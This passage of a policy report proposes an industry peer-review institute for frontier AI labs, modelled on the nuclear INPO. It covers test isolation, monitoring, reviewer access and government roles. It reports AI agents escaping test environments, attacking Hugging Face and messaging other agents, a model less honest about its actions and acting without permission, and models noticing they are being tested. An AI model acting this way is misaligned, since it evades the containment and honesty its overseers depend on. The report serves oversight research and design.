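American commercial power reactors also all use ordinary water as a coolant, so a lesson from one plant often applies to others. Plants also have events that are easy to count, such as scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a reactor. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic scrams a year and produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have. By 2007 most plants had no automatic scrams and the median plant produced over 91 percent. These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to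 INPO, but they help a reviewer tell whether a plant is getting better or worse.

Frontier AI has nothing like this stock of reports, although the Frontier Model Forum's members have an agreement on exchanging warnings.

Developers differ, and their models change so quickly that a lesson about one may not apply to the next. OpenAI, for example, had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a new version within about a month. But every lab has to isolate its tests, watch its models and decide when to stop. When INPO wrote its *Principles for Excellence in Nuclear Supplier Performance* (2023) for firms that sell very different materials and services, it deliberately kept the principles general.

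AI labs could also count events, such as escapes from test environments, but they would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company continually has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems. If the institute counted every attempt, OpenAI would look worse than a lab that never checked. The institute would have to separate drills from accidents and avoid penalizing labs for finding their own weaknesses. The nuclear industry also took a long time to get comparable figures. Place told Gallier that all the stations INPO deals with, including those abroad, began reporting the same data only about three years ago.

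### Why a model's test scores make a poor grade

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and for alignment (whether a model does what people intend). The tests produce numbers, so an institute might be tempted to base its grades on them.

One problem is that models become too capable for the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests. With 30 attempts at each task, the model solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. Once models score near the maximum on a test, their scores no longer show how much more dangerous one is than another.

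Models may also notice that they are being tested, which would make their good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

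Scores also depend on the test set-up, so two honest testers could put the same model on opposite sides of a danger threshold. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), UK AISI had models attack simulated computer networks. Letting them process 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 percent. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in one attack, while the best single run in the study completed 22.

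Some failures appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed in new ways when employees began using it, although it had been through the company's usual tests. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

Model tests are still worth running. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to press on with a task without asking permission. A review team would do better to assess how a developer tests its models than to grade the models' scores. It could ask whether the tests are hard enough to reveal a problem, whether testers gave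 the model a fair chance to show what it can do, and whether a bad result has ever changed a decision.

### What older industries can lend

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that examining models in isolation misses much of the risk, which also depends on a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A model can do harm without being released, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

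The nuclear industry has plenty of experience judging organisations. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists about 50 objectives. Some deal with fuel, water chemistry or radiation and are no use to an AI lab, but many describe how to run any hazardous operation, and an institute could adapt those.

| What the team reviews | Nearest WANO objective | A question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
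| Access control | None | Who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and who approved their access? |
| Isolation of test environments | Staff keep the plant consistent with its approved design | Do the actual network connections match the approved ones? |
| Monitoring | Managers scrutinise safety constantly and respond promptly to decline | Which test runs does nobody monitor? |
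| Incident reporting | Staff share experience from inside and outside the company and use it to prevent events | What has the company changed because of another lab's accident? |
| Authority to stop a run | Leaders intervene at the earliest signs of decline | Who last stopped a run, and what happened to that person? |
| Staffing | The company develops and keeps qualified people | Can the company handle a serious alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? |
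| Safety culture | Safety is the overriding priority | What happened when a safety concern last threatened a release date? |

WANO's list has no objective for security, so criteria for access control would have to come from elsewhere. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments.

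The nuclear objectives were also written for a hazard that does not try to escape, whereas an AI system might look for gaps in its containment or leave messages for other AI systems. A team reviewing an AI lab would therefore need people who know how to attack computer systems, as well as people who know how to run an organisation safely.

### Raw material for the criteria

AI developers and their critics have already written much of what an institute would need. They broadly agree that a developer should test a model for severe risks before releasing it, protect its weights, deal with incidents and make someone responsible for safety. They disagree more about how far these duties extend and how to tell whether a company has met them.

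METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. In one passage it compares three policies, all of which include oversight by a board or outsiders only as something to explore. The frameworks set very different standards. In August 2025, xAI's framework allowed the company to deploy a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. A reviewer could easily check that, but a model could pass and still lie often.

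The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a standard for organisations. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assess severe risks, assign responsibility for them, promote a healthy risk culture and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta might therefore be less willing to join an institute that used the Code's wording.

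The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, while California's frontier AI law generally gives it 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Both deadlines would be too slow for labs that needed to warn one another about a flaw in software they all used.

Legal duties can also require less than a company already claims to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets the European and Californian requirements, covers models it has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally. But OpenAI's November post describes monitoring every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A review team that relied on the framework would hold OpenAI to a lower standard than the one the post describes.

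OpenAI has also proposed that developers write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company accepts that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Even an imperfect safety case would give reviewers claims to check against what they saw on a visit.

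The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports would help with methods, but outside groups are more willing to judge companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on 33 indicators. The same month SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies on their risk management.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
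| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

Both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they differed on whether Google DeepMind or Meta did better. They also had to rely mainly on what companies disclosed, so a lab with sound practices could score badly if it disclosed little about them. An institute could borrow some of their indicators and use its visits to check what they had to infer from documents.

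### A sample objective: isolating AI agents during tests

Isolating test environments is a good place to start, because several labs have failed at it and published some of the details. An objective in WANO's style might read: *AI agents under test can reach only the systems and other agents that the test requires, and staff promptly detect and stop any breach.* The table lists five possible criteria and a way to check each on a visit.

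| Criterion | Check on a visit |
|---|---|
| 1. Before each run, someone outside the test team confirms that the environment has only the connections on an approved list. | Choose several current runs and try to reach an outside address from each. |
| 2. Independent barriers separate the agents from the internet and from agents in other tests, so that no single mistake lets them out. | Have the lab's engineers switch off one barrier in a copy of the environment and see whether the next one holds. |
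| 3. Monitoring covers every run, including messages between agents, and a serious alert reaches a trained person within minutes at any hour. | Stage a harmless breach at night and time the response. |
| 4. The person on duty can stop a run without asking a manager, and the stop works. | Ask that person to stop a suitable run, and interview staff privately about earlier stops. |
| 5. Staff report unexplained behaviour to every team running similar tests, and nobody restarts the affected work until someone has explained it. | Follow two past anomalies from the first sighting to the repair. |

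Published figures suggest how quickly a good lab should react. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the September incident in which a model reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But if this was the incident in which the kill switch failed, the model still ran for more than two hours, and the detection time alone would make OpenAI's response look better than it was. OpenAI has since set up a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and a review team could check this by timing a shutdown.

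OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what that attack looked like. A reviewer from another lab could stage a breach the engineers had not seen.

INPO found that the plants with its best grades, 1 and 2, had strong leaders who were critical of their own work and did not tolerate complacency. Plants graded 3 or 4 often had leaders who did not set high standards and staff who were weak at finding their own faults. INPO grades a whole plant, but an AI institute could apply the same scale to a single objective.

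A lab rated 1 for isolation would pass nearly all the checks. Its staff would have found most of the remaining gaps themselves and could show what they were doing about them. The person on duty would stop the run at once, and other employees could describe times they had stopped a run and not suffered for it. The lab would not have to be perfect, just as a plant can be excellent by WANO's standards without meeting every criterion under an objective.

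A lab rated 4 might have equally good written rules, but its engineers would have opened connections that nobody reviewed, and some runs would have no monitoring. The person on duty would want to call an executive before stopping anything. When agents did something odd, one team would treat it as a technical fault and restart the work, while another already knew the real cause.

OpenAI's practice before the July attack looks more like a 4 than a 1. One team discovered the agents' messages, but that did not stop others from restarting the tests, and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in those tests. A review team could have found that monitoring gap in June without predicting the attack.

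No visit could show that the barriers would hold against the next, more capable model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions on which their findings depend and withdraw them when those conditions change. A grade for isolation could lapse when a lab begins training a much stronger model. INPO's two-year interval between visits would be far too long.

### Whether early criteria would do more harm than good

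In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues warn that specific rules for frontier AI can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Events in 2026 give this warning some support. In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting all of it (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI tightened its model isolation that month, but another model reached the internet in September. Criteria copied from OpenAI's practice in July or August would have recommended controls that were about to fail.

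Ratings could make this worse. A lab that wanted a good grade might keep a method that reviewers recognised even when a newer one would be safer. It might also move engineers from fixing systems to writing documents about them. Devanney says INPO is obsessed with paperwork, and a young AI institute would have less experience in judging whether a lab with good paperwork is safe. A grade of 1 could then give executives unwarranted confidence.

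One reply is that INPO also learned as it went. It was evaluating plants before it began giving them overall assessments, which grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives, and it turned these assessments into numbers only later. The industry agreed on a common set of performance indicators in the mid-1980s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's steel lid, and INPO concluded that shortcomings in safety culture had contributed. INPO did not make safety culture the foundation of its criteria until 2005.

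INPO still raises its standards in response to problems. When significant engineering events became more common in 2014, it issued new recommendations that became a lasting standard for every plant, according to its chapter of the NRC's national report. INPO also leaves members some choice of method. In a guideline on improving performance, it asked utilities to carry out the intent but accepted that they might do so in different ways.

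Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar order for regulators, who would start with general principles, watch closely how companies apply them and add more detailed rules as they learn. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules for it. Reviewers whose regular job is running tests at a rival lab should be even better at judging this, although they would bring their own employers' habits with them.

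INPO had years to improve its criteria while reactors changed slowly, and the NRC enforced minimum standards throughout. An AI institute would have to improve its criteria faster and with less legal backing. This is a stronger argument for keeping the criteria general than for having none. The sample objective does not tell a lab which software to use, so it could still apply after a change in technology made the checks obsolete. A committee could revise the checks every few months and after every serious incident.

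Practice is therefore mature enough for reviewers to judge how a lab isolates, monitors and stops its models, and how it responds to warnings, but not for them to grade the safety of the models. Even when reviewing organisations, the institute could follow INPO and hold its first reviews without overall grades, recording only strengths and areas for improvement. This would put less pressure on chief executives, because they could not easily see which lab was worst. It would also give reviewers from different companies time to find out whether they reach the same verdict on the same lab, which they would have to do before anyone could trust their grades.

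## Review teams, access and the protection of company secrets

Reviewers from several companies would have to enter a laboratory to judge it, and some of what they saw there would be valuable to their own employers. Utilities take this risk whenever INPO visits. For a frontier developer, the size of the risk would depend on what a review team needs to see.

### Two weeks inside a laboratory

Suppose the institute sends 12 people to an AI lab for two weeks to review how the lab isolates, monitors and stops its AI agents during tests. This hypothetical visit follows the same order of events as an INPO review.

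The institute chooses the team about two months ahead. It wants people who have run such tests, and most of them work for the host's competitors. The host can object to a reviewer with a specific conflict of interest, but it can't choose the reviewers itself. A visitor who spends two weeks among the host's engineers will learn which of them are good and which are unhappy, so the host has to worry about losing staff even if the visitor reads no documents.

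The host then prepares a list of current test runs, a diagram of the test network, a year's record of serious alerts and its own internal reviews. A competitor could use the list of runs to work out how many models the host is developing and perhaps when it will release them. The host can use codenames for the models, because the team can choose runs to inspect without knowing which model is in them. The network diagram would help a hacker or a foreign intelligence service more than another lab, and the host might insist on showing it only on site.

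The reviewers announce which runs they will examine on the first Monday, so the host has no time to clean them up. They spend the rest of the week testing the barriers around those runs and the host's response to a staged breach. If they do this well, they will find unrepaired security weaknesses, and their notes could help an attacker break in until the host fixes them. The reviewers should therefore keep their notes on the host's computers and report anything urgent the same day.

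Reviewers can't easily inspect how a host company monitors its AI agents without seeing secrets. To judge whether the host would notice an agent misbehaving, they have to read records of what its agents did, including their written reasoning. A competitor could learn from these records what an unreleased model can do and, with enough of them, train its own model to imitate it. The host can limit this risk by letting the team read a sample on site. Reviewers don't need the model's weights to check how well the host protects them, because they can look at who has copied the weights and who gave permission.

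Reviewers can also check most barriers without knowing how the host trained the model. But if an agent keeps trying to get out, they will want to know whether its training rewarded that behaviour. To find out, they would have to see the training tasks and how the host scored them, which are among its most valuable secrets.

In the second week the team interviews several dozen people in private, including night staff and any employee who asks to talk. The host fears that one of them will mention an unpublished result. The team spends the last few days writing its report, lets the host correct errors of fact, and presents its findings to the chief executive at the exit meeting. The host then also worries that someone suing the company could try to obtain the report.

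### Why utilities can lend their experts

Utilities can accept this kind of openness because they rarely compete for customers. Many have a local monopoly. Others sell power in competitive wholesale markets, but learning how another utility shortened a refuelling outage does not let them take its customers. Many of the important technical secrets belong to the companies that designed the reactors. A utility that lends INPO an engineer therefore gives up little more than that person's time.

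An AI company's customers can often switch to another model in an afternoon, and its rivals may be only months behind. A visiting reviewer who remembers one good idea about training could shorten that gap without copying any files. For this reason, Victor doubted in the Los Angeles Times that AI firms would lend their key employees.

His alternative, a permanent staff of well-paid engineers, would remove the divided loyalty. These reviewers would soon have seen inside more labs than anyone else. But their experience of building frontier models would go out of date, probably faster than a nuclear inspector's does, and each reviewer would know the secrets of every member.

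Engineers who have recently left a lab know current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditing. A year's wait would make an engineer less likely to review close colleagues or to go easy on a future employer, but much of the knowledge that made the engineer worth hiring would be out of date by then. Some engineers would still own shares in their old company, and the institute would have to make them disclose or sell those shares.

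Academics have less commercial use for a lab's secrets, though some depend on AI companies for grants or computing power. They can judge whether the host designed a test well and whether its staff feel able to report a problem, but few have run thousands of AI agents at once.

The institute could also keep using reviewers seconded from member companies but bar them from reviewing their employer's closest rivals. An engineer from Cohere might then review Meta. The rule would be least useful for the leading labs, because the people with the most relevant experience work for the companies it would exclude. If SAFA's three founders were the only members, they would probably have no eligible reviewers to lend one another.

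### What labs have let outsiders see

Labs have been more willing to admit reviewers who don't work for a competitor. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' unedited reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company, similar to INPO's reports, and a single public one. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR said they had no editorial control. Meta took part even though its chief executive dislikes coordination.

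The investigation after the Hugging Face attack was less orderly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and the investigators initially planned only two days on site, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. The investigators said they had edited the report's structure and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. Reviewers who depend on invitations face that concern every time, whereas INPO's members have agreed to visits in advance.

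The investigators also had too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident. A review team with two weeks on site would have the same problem unless it limited itself to a few runs and examined them thoroughly.

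Amodei wants a more permanent arrangement. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks, as Holland & Knight explains. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. But a bank does not choose its supervisors. Victor thinks embedded evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but would lack the independence the job needs.

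The companies then had to decide what evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that it had let in six METR employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.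 Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can demand redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them. An INPO-style team might find this part of the programme more open than it expected.

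Access to people is much narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet.

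According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

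These terms would suit an examination of models better than a review of the company. The team that discovered the agents' messages in May had information that the people running later tests needed. A reviewer could have learned this from an unplanned conversation, but might not have known in advance which people to ask OpenAI for approval to speak to.

### When the tester is a competitor

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse, and that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users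 too readily. Both published the results that August.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the release of GPT-5, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. OpenAI had also been comparing Claude with its own models on programming, writing and safety, and called this normal industry practice. Anthropic continued to allow access for safety evaluation. The dispute shows how hard it can be to separate safety testing from studying a competitor, since a company can learn from a rival's model while doing either.

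The mutual-testing agreement the two companies have reportedly discussed since then would cover only commercially available models. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that it was unclear whether they had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents. Musk proposes that competitors test models before release, which would expose more than testing released models. According to La Tercera, he conceded that this might not be perfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. None of these arrangements would put a competitor's employee inside a lab.

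### Safeguards and their weak points

Anthropic limits what it reveals by sorting evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the highest tier, which gives it access similar to an employee's. An institute could use tiers within a single team, so that everyone saw the interview notes but only two permanent employees saw the training tasks. However, information showing that a model is dangerous may also be a valuable trade secret. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Someone other than the host would need to settle these disputes.

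If reviewers read documents in a room on the host's premises, without phones or copying, the documents are better protected, but reviewers can still remember the ideas in them. The host also decides what goes into the room, and the missing transcripts at OpenAI show how easily a team can start work with an incomplete record. Labs have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators. That might prevent some leaks, but few people would criticise their managers in front of an observer from their own company.

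Companies planning a merger often use clean teams, small groups who see both sides' confidential data and pass on only their conclusions. In a lab review, members might have to stay away from model development for a year afterwards. A permanent inspector could easily accept this, but an engineer on loan could not return to the same job during that year, and the employer would lose much of the benefit of lending them.

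If the host and the reviewers' employers promised not to hire each other's staff, they could break antitrust law, because they are competitors. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. The institute would face less legal risk if it restricted which labs its reviewers visited rather than where they could work afterward.

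Some findings can circulate without technical detail. Any lab can learn from a report that a member restarted its tests before explaining a strange server outage. Security flaws need more detail, because a report of "a flaw in its network settings" helps nobody. The institute could wait until the host had repaired the flaw and then give the details to a few specialists at each company.

A contract could also make the institute or a reviewer's employer pay for leaks. This would discourage carelessness, but the host would struggle to prove that a rival had used one remembered idea, because labs often discover the same methods independently. By contrast, when Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, it could point to about 14,000 files that an engineer had allegedly downloaded. The damages might also exceed what a non-profit could pay, and fear of them could make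 reviewers too cautious. The contract would need to exempt warnings to the authorities about serious danger.

The institute would also have to protect itself from theft. METR (2026) describes assigning information to six levels of confidentiality, using animal codenames for unreleased models, and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see what a model wrote. Attackers still stole a key from METR this year, though it gave access only to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An institute that held details of every leading lab's security weaknesses would attract more determined attackers.

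### Which parts need a competitor

Outsiders have already done much of the technical work that a review team might want a rival's engineers to do. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI.

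Outsiders can also criticise a lab's reasoning without a competitor's help. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's report on its own risks did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, the evidence available to the reviewers included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

| Part of the review | Who could do it |
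|---|---|
| Testing barriers and timing the response to a breach | Security specialists on the permanent staff |
| Looking for gaps in monitoring | AI safety researchers from outside the labs |
| Judging authority, staffing and safety culture | People with experience of other hazardous industries, helped by someone who knows AI labs |
| Finding out whether training encouraged bad behaviour | Permanent staff or former lab engineers, under the tightest restrictions |
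| Deciding whether a better precaution is practical | Engineers who currently do the same work at another lab |

A competitor's engineer is most useful for checking containment. If the host claims that an extra barrier would delay every test by a week, a permanent inspector may have to accept this. An engineer who already works behind such a barrier will know if the claim is wrong, and can also take the host's good practices back to their own company. The institute could bring in two or three such engineers for the containment checks and keep them away from the training tasks and the agents' transcripts. The host would still have to trust them with knowledge of its unrepaired weaknesses. But if their companies copied its containment methods, the host would lose little commercially and would be safer from accidents at those companies.

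## Dividing the work with government AI institutes

Engineers from a rival lab can judge a containment system, but they usually can't tell whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work, because much of the knowledge they would need is classified. They also have no authority to stop a release. A peer-review institute would therefore have to share the work with governments, as INPO does with the NRC.

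### What passes between INPO and the NRC

The NRC publicly enforces a legal minimum, while INPO privately advises plants on how to exceed it. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) sets out the agreement between them in detail. A December 2022 version replaced it, and the NRC scheduled its 2026 annual meeting with INPO under that version for 26 August.

The 2007 agreement is not legally binding, so the NRC can depart from it whenever its duties require. INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read its evaluation reports at the plant. The NRC normally leaves INPO to see that members correct the weaknesses those reports identify, and steps in only when it has no other reasonable way to deal with a significant safety problem. If a utility learns from an INPO evaluation that it has broken a federal rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the utility found itself, which generally earns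 more lenient treatment and so gives utilities less reason to hope that INPO finds nothing.

Such an arrangement could tempt a regulator to leave its own job to the industry. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined this risk. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read every INPO report on that plant and confirm that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety issue. They could not keep the report or base regulatory action on it. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

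The auditors did find two places where the NRC had reduced its own work. In 1982 it cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work more thoroughly. And about 12 times in two years, it dropped a planned safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. INPO's warnings, unlike NRC notices, are not public, so the public lost information that the industry still received. The auditors recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

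### What governments can do now

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major frontier labs, but Meta is not among them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

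These tests can find serious faults. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them. But CAISI is small for the job. In 2024 Congress allotted its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, less than a tenth of INPO's current budget.

UK AISI is larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It is part of Britain's science and technology department and has tested how models perform in simulated network attacks and how well their safeguards prevent biological misuse. It also relies on companies' consent, which is why Anthropic could decline to submit Claude Mythos 5.1.

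The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, and its powers apply only to models offered in the EU.

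### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks developers to submit certain advanced models for federal review 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, runs the classified benchmarks for this review, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains.

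Trump had planned to sign a version of the executive order on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that version as similar to the final one, but The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. They may be describing different drafts.

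Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that the administration later completed the testing framework and invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review it, and that participation remained voluntary. Enterprise DNA is a business-training company, so its website is weak evidence for a White House decision.

The government has sometimes acted without waiting for companies to volunteer. Claims Journal reported that, in the same month as the order, the government used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. It can therefore already interrupt a release, but with a tool designed for another purpose and no agreed standard for when to use it.

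### Who should do which job

**Tests that need classified knowledge** belong with governments. A tester needs to know how real weapons and cyber operations work to judge whether a model's help would be dangerous, and a detailed result could help an attacker. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former officials and policy specialists, discuss the proposed FINRA-style regulator in a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They recommend that a small group with security clearances tell testers what they need to know about current threats but not write the tests. They also recommend sorting results from the start into public ratings, confidential findings for the lab and classified details. Peer reviewers could then check that a company had acted on a classified warning without learning exactly what the model could do.

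**Other tests of models before release** are harder to assign, and SAFA's planners disagree about them. According to 李, some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to the evaluations it already runs. The group had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would avoid duplicating each other's work.

CAISI's shortage of resources is a good reason for labs to pay for more testing, but not for their own organisation to decide which models pass. Nguyen and colleagues would use industry money to build shared testing tools and leave the evaluations to institutions such as RAND, working with civil-rights organisations. They would not let any AI company's money influence the definition of "safe". This is stricter than nuclear practice, since the NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. But those fees are compulsory,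 so a utility can't withhold them after a bad inspection. Nguyen and colleagues address the risk of a lab withholding money by proposing multiyear agreements that commit it to provide both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally.

**Inspecting company practice** suits the peer-review institute best. CAISI's agreements concern models, and its staff have less experience of running a frontier lab than engineers who work at one. Employees may also speak more openly to someone who can't punish their company. Nguyen and colleagues likewise favour continuous monitoring and certifying a company's processes over certifying one model at one moment, because models change so quickly.

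Management reviews still need to be paired with technical tests. In 1984 NRC inspectors examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor. According to GAO, the NRC then developed inspections that examined the hardware of individual safety systems. An AI lab with conscientious managers could similarly have an open network connection that nobody knew about.

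**Collecting incidents** needs a private channel and a public one. Labs would probably tell an institute about near misses they would hesitate to report to an agency, and the institute could circulate the lessons without naming the lab. Government should collect reports of incidents that harm outsiders or reveal a serious danger, and publish what it safely can. The June order provides for a clearing house run by the Treasury with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but Wilson Sonsini describes the clearing house's work as finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. A lab's failure to tell one team what another had discovered would not fit easily into that work. To avoid the loss of information that GAO found, the government should issue its own public warning even when the institute has alerted the labs.

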